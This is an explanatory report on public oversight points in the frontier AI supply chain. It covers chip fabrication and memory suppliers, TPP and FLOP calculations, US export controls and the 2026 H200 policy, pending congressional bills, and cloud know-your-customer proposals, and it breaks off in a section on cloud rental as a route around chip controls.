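# Where public oversight can be exercised along the frontier AI supply chain

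## The frontier AI supply chain and what public oversight means

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. Companies make these models by running vast numbers of calculations over vast amounts of data, on processors that very few firms can produce. The frontier AI supply chain is the sequence of industries this work depends on, from makers of chip-printing machines, chip factories, data centres and cloud companies to the developers who train the models and sell their use. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traced the chain behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and extended it back to the mines and forward to electronic waste. Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's chips, obtained tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies.

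Public oversight of the chain means that a public authority can find out what is happening at some stage and act on what it finds. Much of the debate concerns compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the hardware that supplies it. The central piece of that hardware is the AI chip, a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires, such as Nvidia's H100.

### The chain, from lithography to user

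Chipmaking begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto thin silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which makes the general case for governing AI through its hardware, notes that these machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. It also reports a dissenting view that manufacturers could produce high-end chips without EUV if they accepted a large loss of efficiency.

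ASML's most important customer is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75 per cent of this contract manufacturing market, Samsung of South Korea 6 per cent and SMIC of China 5 per cent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 per cent for the previous quarter. Both figures cover all types of chips, including those for phones. Muldoon and colleagues put TSMC's share of AI chips alone at about 90 per cent, citing the 2024 paper by Sastry and others. For some time TSMC made its most advanced chips only in Taiwan, but it has since built plants in Arizona for about $40 billion. It also has new rivals. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2-nanometre"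 generation to market before TSMC did. Samsung has not yet gained market share as a result, and Counterpoint Research regards its yield, the proportion of chips that work, as the key to winning orders for advanced chips.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three firms make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 and Micron of the United States at 18. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15, so the order among the suppliers shifts quickly, though the group stays small. The Chinese firm CXMT has reached 10 per cent of the wider market for working memory but does not appear among the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging then joins processor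 and memory into one unit, and TSMC is strong in this step too. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports that TSMC has raised the monthly target for its main packaging process to 125,000 wafers.

Nvidia owns none of these factories. It designs the chips that carry its name and pays other companies to make them. Muldoon and colleagues cite an estimate that it holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for top-end AI chips. AMD and Broadcom, also American, buy advanced manufacturing for AI chips too, and Google designs its own. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) lists Nvidia as the largest source of demand for high-bandwidth memory and Google as the fastest-growing.

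Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that Huawei aims to produce 600,000 of its best chips in 2026. A US official said in 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips that year. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Washington think tank IFP, forecast that China's output of AI chips would be 1 to 2 per cent of US production in 2026. IFP was arguing against selling to China, and its forecast depends on bottlenecks in Chinese manufacturing that Chinese firms are working to remove.

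The chips then go into data centres, which need land, cooling and above all electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Projects have since grown much larger, and OpenAI's Stargate programme covers nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity, according to CEPA. In the United States, waiting for a grid connection takes years. American companies are the largest builders and do much of their building at home, though the Gulf states want some of the capacity. When the US government considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, officials deliberated over where the capacity would be located, who would run it and what obligations would come with access.

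Most AI development takes place on chips that developers rent through the cloud. Three American hyperscalers (companies that own and rent out very large data centres), Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold about two thirds of the world's cloud capacity, according to a 2024 figure that Muldoon and colleagues cite. *An Evolving AI Supply Chain* (Mulani, 2025) describes a growing market in "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips and little else. Cloud providers and developers can be closely tied. For example, OpenAI first trained ChatGPT on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it.

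The leading developers in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek some way behind. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, commonly charging by the amount of text the model processes. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A developer can therefore cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but not someone running a downloaded copy on their own hardware.

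### Monitoring and control

Oversight has two parts, monitoring and control, which people often treat as one. Monitoring means getting information, while control means permitting an activity, stopping it, setting its price or owning the means to carry it out.

American export rules include examples of both monitoring and control. Under a January 2025 rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security corrected in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip designer that wants "authorized" status must agree to give certain information to the factory that makes its chips. The factory must pass that information to the Bureau, which helps officials monitor who is having advanced chips made. The Bureau exercises control through licences. A company needs one to sell Nvidia's H200 to a Chinese customer, and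 the Bureau can refuse it.

In practice, monitoring and control tend to go together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets the terms for those H200 sales, requires applicants to state how many of the chips they have shipped to customers in the United States and to name any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Officials learn these things only because the seller needs their permission. Control also depends on monitoring. Sastry and colleagues point out that a law requiring safety measures during training can lead to penalties only if somebody in authority learns of the breach. They divide the subject slightly differently, into visibility, allocation (influencing who gets to build what) and enforcement. Visibility corresponds to monitoring, and the other two are uses of control.

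### Why compute looks easier to govern than the other inputs

A developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues compare the four inputs, and the trained model that comes out, on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
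| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Detectability is how easily an outsider can tell that an input is present. A large AI data centre is easy to detect because it is an industrial building with heavy cooling and a large power supply, and its owner needs permits and an electricity contract before it can open. An algorithm is harder to detect because it may be only a few pages of code on a laptop. But most large data centres also host ordinary computing, and a satellite photograph cannot show whether a company is training a frontier model or serving video. To find out, an authority needs the operator's records, which raises privacy and trade secret problems.

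Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging the network cable. It is also rivalrous, meaning that two customers cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Published data and algorithms are neither excludable nor rivalrous. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

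Quantifiability is whether an authority can measure the input well enough to write a rule about it. Officials can count chips, and chips have published specifications for speed, memory and networking. Researchers have citation counts, but these are misleading when compared across fields and favour older researchers, so no legislature would want to base a threshold on them.

Supply chain concentration matters because rules are easier to apply to a few companies than to thousands. It is also the property most likely to change over time, as the paper acknowledges. So far, fabrication has become more concentrated. TSMC's share in Counterpoint Research's series rose from 65 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Despite this concentration, Muldoon and colleagues describe the chain as largely opaque, since many of its companies treat the names of their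 suppliers and the services they buy as strategic secrets.

The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. The comparison is still hard to dispute for the largest models, but it is much weaker for small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous, and for copies of already trained models.

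### How the inputs relate to place

Governments have authority over territory, so it helps to sort the same inputs by how firmly they are tied to a place.

Sites, grid connections and factories are fixed, so a company can build its next data centre in another country but cannot move an existing one. Its place in the queue for a grid connection is also useless elsewhere. Chips and researchers can move, but chips need freight, a new building to house them and sometimes a licence, and researchers need a visa and a reason to leave. Governments influence the movement of researchers through visas and research funding, but freedom of association and other civil liberties rightly limit this influence.

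A customer in one country can train a model on chips in another, and only data crosses the border. An H100 is subject to the law of the country where it is installed, but its output goes wherever the customer is, so a rule about where the chip may be does not determine who may use it. American officials evidently have this in mind when they ask exporters for lists of remote users.

Weights, algorithms and data can all be copied, though secrecy slows the copying. Sastry and colleagues expected frontier developers to disclose less and less about their methods, and note that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. But once weights are published or stolen, they can't be recalled, and running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips where training took many thousands. Sastry and colleagues give this difference in scale as their main reason for overseeing development as well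 as deployment, since an authority has a fair chance of noticing a training run but is unlikely to find every copy afterwards.

### FLOP and TPP

Rules about compute rely on two units. FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication on numbers with fractions. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size, and some laws on developers start to apply above a set total. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and multiplying speed by time gives the total. Take the cluster of 20,000 H100s again. Each chip can perform at most about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the cluster achieves 40 per cent of that maximum (an assumption for the sake of the example) and runs for 90 days, the sum is

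20,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Total processing performance, or TPP, rates a single chip for the purposes of US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication followed by one addition, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

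For the standard version of the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the model has zeros in the right places, and TPP leaves sparsity out, as Tom's Hardware explained in *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. Halving gives 989.5. This number already counts each step as two operations, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS, and

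TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, but its TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a designer cannot lower a chip's score merely by quoting its speed on longer numbers. The top class of controlled chips begins at a TPP of 4,800, and one H100 has more than three times that.

TPP does not measure memory performance. IFP notes that the H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, and therefore the same TPP. But the H200 moves data to and from memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, and is the better chip for running large models. The 2026 rule on sales to China therefore sets separate ceilings for TPP, at 21,000, and for memory bandwidth. IFP argues that per-chip figures also have limited strategic relevance where buyers can network chips into clusters with as much total power as they can pay for.

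Advocates have proposed five points at which governments could exercise oversight: the supply of chips, the contracts under which cloud companies rent out compute, safety regulation of developers, a tax on compute, and public investment in the infrastructure or public ownership of it. How well any of them would work depends heavily on three questions about which informed people disagree: whether a government can tell where chips go after their sale, whether AI development moves elsewhere when one jurisdiction acts alone, and whether frontier AI will continue to need large computing clusters.

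## The case for controlling chip supply

Governments have exercised more control over chips than over any other part of the supply chain. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and has rewritten the terms several times. Politicians who defend these controls mostly want to slow China's military and its AI companies. In a Senate Banking Committee (2026) statement, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, described "an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party", and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called selling advanced chips to China "bad in the short run and worse in the long run". But their reasons for targeting chips would also apply to a government with other aims, such as making developers follow safety rules.

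Supporters of controlling chip supply point to the small number of makers. TSMC, ASML and the three memory firms are all in the United States or in places friendly to it. A government with influence over these companies does not have to find and inspect every AI developer in the world.

A chip is also a physical product, and the seller needs permission before shipping it. Officials can therefore refuse a sale without first discovering an offence. They have no similar chance to block an algorithm or already published model weights.

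Finally, a buyer who cannot get Nvidia chips has only worse and more expensive substitutes in the short term. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons. US controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale that frontier training requires, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented compared with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though it says they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they have to.

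A government that decides who may have chips can also attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the buyer to guard the chips, report how it uses them or screen its customers. These conditions extend the government's influence to data centres and developers further down the chain.

### How a US licence reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan and a dealer in Germany wants to sell it to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chip need never enter the United States, and neither the dealer nor the buyer is American. The dealer still needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The reasoning goes like this:

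1. US export law covers goods in the United States, goods of American origin and, under the foreign direct product rule, some goods that companies abroad make with American technology. TSMC's factories use American machines, and chip designers use American software. The H100 is therefore a "direct product" of American technology, and the Bureau can claim authority over it.
2. The Bureau compares the chip with the performance limits on its control list. The H100's TPP puts it well inside the top class. Chips with a lower TPP can also need a licence if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is high. Without that second test, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit.
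3. The Bureau looks at the destination and at who owns the buyer. A German-owned company could have the chip without a licence. The subsidiary cannot, because its parent is in China.
4. The dealer applies, and officials from Commerce and other departments review the application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. The presumption of denial applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so the dealer will almost certainly get a refusal.

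A German dealer has reason to obey the foreign direct product rule because American technology is hard to do without. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which discusses the rule as it would apply to toolmakers, explains that the United States could in theory fine a company that defied it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Washington used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, two years before the general controls on AI chips began.

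The rule gives the Bureau authority over a factory's advanced chips only if they are made with American tools, software or components. Chinese toolmakers are trying to make it possible to produce such chips without any of these, so advocates of chip control care as much about chipmaking equipment as about chips.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 controls covered AI chips, equipment for advanced chip factories in China, and Americans who helped those factories. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed was equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the full processing speed but slower links, and sold them without licences.

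In October 2023 the Bureau replaced its test of link speed with one of performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, because chips might pass through them to China, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent company. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia responded with the H20, which met neither condition because its TPP was 2,368 and its density was about 2.9. The TPP figures in the table are calculated from Nvidia's advertised speeds.

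| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
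| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia could design chips to fit each published limit. The H800 was the worst failure of the 2022 rule, since it processed as fast as an H100 and differed only in its slower links to other chips. The H20 was much weaker for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which suited it to running trained models. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Within months the government agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

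The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, extended the system from China to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most countries were in the middle tier, where each had a default allowance of about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) up to the end of 2027. A customer could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting against the allowance. Large cloud companies could exceed the allowance if they met security standards and limits on where they put their computing power. A company from the top tier had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

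The rule also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. That threshold is somewhat more than 20,000 H100s could perform in 90 days. The Bureau claimed authority even over weights trained abroad, if they were trained on controlled American chips. Until then, the foreign direct product rule had covered chips made in Taiwan with American machines, and this would have extended it to models trained on such chips.

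Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, saying the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Nobody therefore knows how the allowances or the control on weights would have worked. The episode does show that one government believed it could attach extensive conditions to chip sales, and that the next could easily drop them.

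### The H200 policy

The next large change loosened the controls on China. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the administration cleared sales of the H200 to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau's rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The text in the Federal Register (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's advertised speed for the MI325X comes to a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over both limits.

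An exporter must meet many conditions before the Bureau will consider its application on the merits. It must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. For each product, the computing power it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no better than the application states. The buyer must describe its physical security and its know-your-customer checks. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence without the Bureau's agreement, a condition that keeps a small part of the Diffusion Rule's control on weights.

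The laboratory must do its testing in the United States, and the new policy covers only exports from there. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States before it can go to China. The rule itself contains no charge, but this route gave the government a way to collect its share of the revenue through a 25 per cent tariff that the president imposed on such chips in the same week.

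The volume limit still allows large exports to China. If American customers had received a million H200s, a seller could apply to send 500,000 to China, nearly as many as the 600,000 of its best chips that Huawei planned to make in all of 2026. Many of the other conditions depend on the Chinese buyer's honesty, since the exporter has to get its information on remote users from the buyer. The Bureau has promised to check certifications routinely by any method it thinks appropriate, but it has little access to data centres in China. The US government also takes a quarter of the revenue, which gives it a financial reason to approve sales.

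### Where the three bills stand

Under present law, the Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An administration can therefore undo its predecessor's export decisions in a few weeks. Three bills in Congress would limit that freedom: the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales; the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, which would require sellers to track where advanced chips go.

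Their sponsors have tried to attach all three to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of each, according to a report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), and the Senate's version of the defence bill came to include all three. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese access to chips in data centres abroad, without endorsing the bills. Congressional scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for export violations, then brought the bills further support.

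On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the three bills in the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last consent the sponsors needed. This made passage likely, since Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

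The AI Overwatch Act has changed considerably since Banks introduced it in April. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would have cancelled existing licences for sales to China and refused new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It would have banned sales of any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the threshold would have been only 4,800, or lower for dense chips, under the same pairs of limits as the 2023 rule. Nvidia could not have avoided the ban by designing a new chip just under 21,000, though one as weak as the H20 would have escaped it. For less powerful chips, the Bureau would have had to send two congressional committees a copy of each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before issuing the licence.

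The version that entered the Senate's defence bill in July was milder on the most advanced chips. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, describes an 18-month extension of the existing ban on those chips. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that sales would not reduce American supply or let unauthorised users reach the chips remotely. Eastland reports that the final version would block sales of chips at Blackwell's level for at least 18 months. The April text gave Congress notice and a 30-day delay but no veto, so Congress would have had to pass a law within the 30 days to stop a sale. The Business Times, however, describes the bill as letting Congress block licences.

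The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) addresses a gap between American and allied export controls. American toolmakers face restrictions on sales to China that Dutch and Japanese companies do not, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which was written in support of the bill. The bill's April text would give American diplomats 150 days, with one possible 90-day extension, to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls. If they failed, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself, using the foreign direct product rule. It could claim authority over any foreign tool that has any American content or contains a chip presumably made with American technology, which would cover nearly every modern machine.

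The bill defines more carefully which tools to control. Officials would list equipment that China cannot yet replace. Equipment would meet that test if Chinese makers supply less than 75 per cent of demand in the countries the bill targets, or if their machines are worse than the market leader's. A Chinese machine would count as good enough only if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be equally willing to use it. Certain tools, including every immersion lithography machine, would have to be on the list regardless.

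The April text would also have required a licence to service restricted machines in Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing applications. It defined servicing to include repairs, training and remote software updates. Eastland reports that negotiators softened this part, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Netherlands has a good deal to lose from either version. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises concerns about the bill's breadth. The bill's preamble calls a diplomatic agreement the best and most sustainable way to align controls, which is hard to reconcile with its 150-day deadline and threat.

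### What the controls have achieved

Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China have collapsed. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report, cites an estimate that Nvidia sold a million H20s in 2024. By August 2026 Nvidia was describing its revenue from chips for Chinese data centres as near zero. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland, but told investors to expect nothing from China in future. American refusals do not fully explain the collapse, since Nvidia could apply for H200 licences from January 2026 and later stopped selling even the H200s it was licensed to sell.

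Chinese production is harder to measure, because outsiders have to estimate it and some of them count chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI chips in 2024, with 805,000 projected for 2025. Both totals are far above the 200,000 that a US official gave as Huawei's limit for 2025. But Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from TSMC despite the controls. That would have been enough for every chip in both years, even if they had all used two dies, as Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, does. So the high figures mostly reflect a failure to keep TSMC's dies from reaching Huawei, and are a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make.

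Those factories have since expanded. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, so SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the main constraint on Huawei's chip production. Huawei is also building its own factories, and the controls do not cover all of them.

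High-bandwidth memory has become the tighter limit. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower alternatives. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This strongly supports the advocates' case, since high-bandwidth memory has three main suppliers and has been controlled only since December 2024. Other Chinese designers have the same difficulty. Cambricon aims to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, but scarce memory and the low proportion of working chips from SMIC could prevent it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

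Controls on lithography have had more mixed results. China has no EUV machines from ASML because the Dutch government has never allowed their export there. But China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands, according to the Vandenberg Coalition. These use deep ultraviolet light with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, though each extra pass takes time and ruins more chips. SMIC makes "7-nanometre" chips this way. Bloomberg's economists saw Huawei's plan to double production as real progress in working around the controls, but noted that its manufacturing was still at 7 nanometres while TSMC and its rivals have reached 2. Immersion machines also need constant servicing by ASML, so the dispute over servicing in the MATCH Act affects factories that China has already built.

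### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls help Huawei, which they are meant to hurt, because if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei has a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Huawei's sales give his argument some support. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Before the controls, such companies would have bought mainly from Nvidia. Their orders give Huawei money for research, and their engineers find faults in its software.

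Advocates reply that Huawei lacks memory and chipmaking machines, which more customers will not supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tries to set an upper limit on what Huawei could achieve, assuming that it makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's output and the power of its chips would grow faster. Even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's level. The Council also argues that Chinese demand is growing so quickly that China's chip shortage will get worse, and that H200 sales would relieve it at America's expense.

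The assumption of 800,000 chips in 2025 is less generous than the Council suggests. The Council calls it double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis was projecting 805,000. The conclusion for 2026 does not depend on this, since Epoch AI reached a similar figure by estimating memory supply, and IFP's forecast for China's total output was lower still. But Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's is a poor guide to whether the controls have sped up Huawei's progress, because nobody can observe how Huawei would have done if Nvidia had competed freely in China.

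The reply is convincing for the next few years and weaker after that. While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a protected market adds little to its output. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow as Chinese production grows through 2030, and by then the revenue and improved software from a protected market could matter a great deal. The shortage also mainly supports controls on memory and machines. In principle the United States could keep those controls and still sell finished chips to China, which would take customers away from Huawei. Advocates of a full ban answer that every chip sold adds to China's computing power at once, whereas any harm to Huawei's business would come later, and might never come if Beijing told companies to buy Chinese anyway. The April text of the AI Overwatch Act would have required the administration to determine whether China would reduce its own chip programme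 if it had access to American chips.

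## The case for oversight through cloud contracts

Chip licences control who may own chips, but most AI developers rent theirs. A cloud company knows more about its customer than a chip seller does. It has a signed contract and payment details, and it records how many chips the customer uses and for how long in order to calculate the bill. It can also end the service in minutes, whereas a government cannot recall chips once they are sold. Advocates of oversight through the cloud want governments to use these ordinary commercial powers. Governments would have few companies to deal with at first, since the three American hyperscalers hold most of the world's cloud capacity.

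### Know-your-customer checks for compute

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government give companies that rent out compute duties modeled on those of banks. An American bank must find out who is opening an account and who owns the company behind it. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000 and warn the Treasury of suspicious ones. Under the proposal, a compute provider would check the identity of customers who wanted more than a set amount of compute, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government.

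Officials would set the threshold with the industry and revise it as the technology changed, so that the checks applied only to frontier developers. The government would need expert staff to run the scheme. It would also need other countries to adopt something similar, or customers could avoid the checks by renting computing power abroad.

Egan and Heim expected officials to get early warning of sudden advances in AI and to be able to control foreign access more precisely than with a ban on chip sales. A provider can let a foreign customer use a hundred chips but not ten thousand, and can suspend the service if the customer's behaviour changes.

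Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect data centres and the model weights stored there against theft. As record keepers, they keep information on large customers for officials to consult. As verifiers, they check what a customer has told the government, such as the size of a training run. As enforcers, they refuse or end service to a customer that breaks the rules.

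The paper argues that providers can do much of this without reading customers' data. They already have most of the information needed to estimate how much compute a customer has used and to tell large-scale training from running finished models. Training typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load from running a model rises and falls with user demand.

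A cloud provider can use the invoice alone to put an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run. If a customer rents the 20,000 H100s of the earlier example for 90 days, the run cannot exceed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what the chips would perform at full theoretical speed. If a legal duty began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider would also need to know how much of that capacity the customer used to tell whether the run had reached the threshold. It could estimate this from power use and network traffic.

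### The American proposals of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making such checks compulsory. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. The department could then have restricted or banned service to particular foreigners.

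In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security made a second proposal, which would have required developers and owners of computing clusters in the United States to file quarterly reports. The reports would have covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits.

The department finished neither rule before President Biden left office. In December 2024, The Asia Group still thought the department might update the customer checks by the end of the year (*Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was the basis for both sets of reports on AI training. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but they also remained a proposal. The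 case for cloud oversight therefore cannot draw on any American record of general customer checks.

### Renting as a way round the chip controls

Export law covers things that cross borders. For nearly twenty years the Bureau held that selling cloud computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The customer receives no chip, software or technology, only the results of a calculation.

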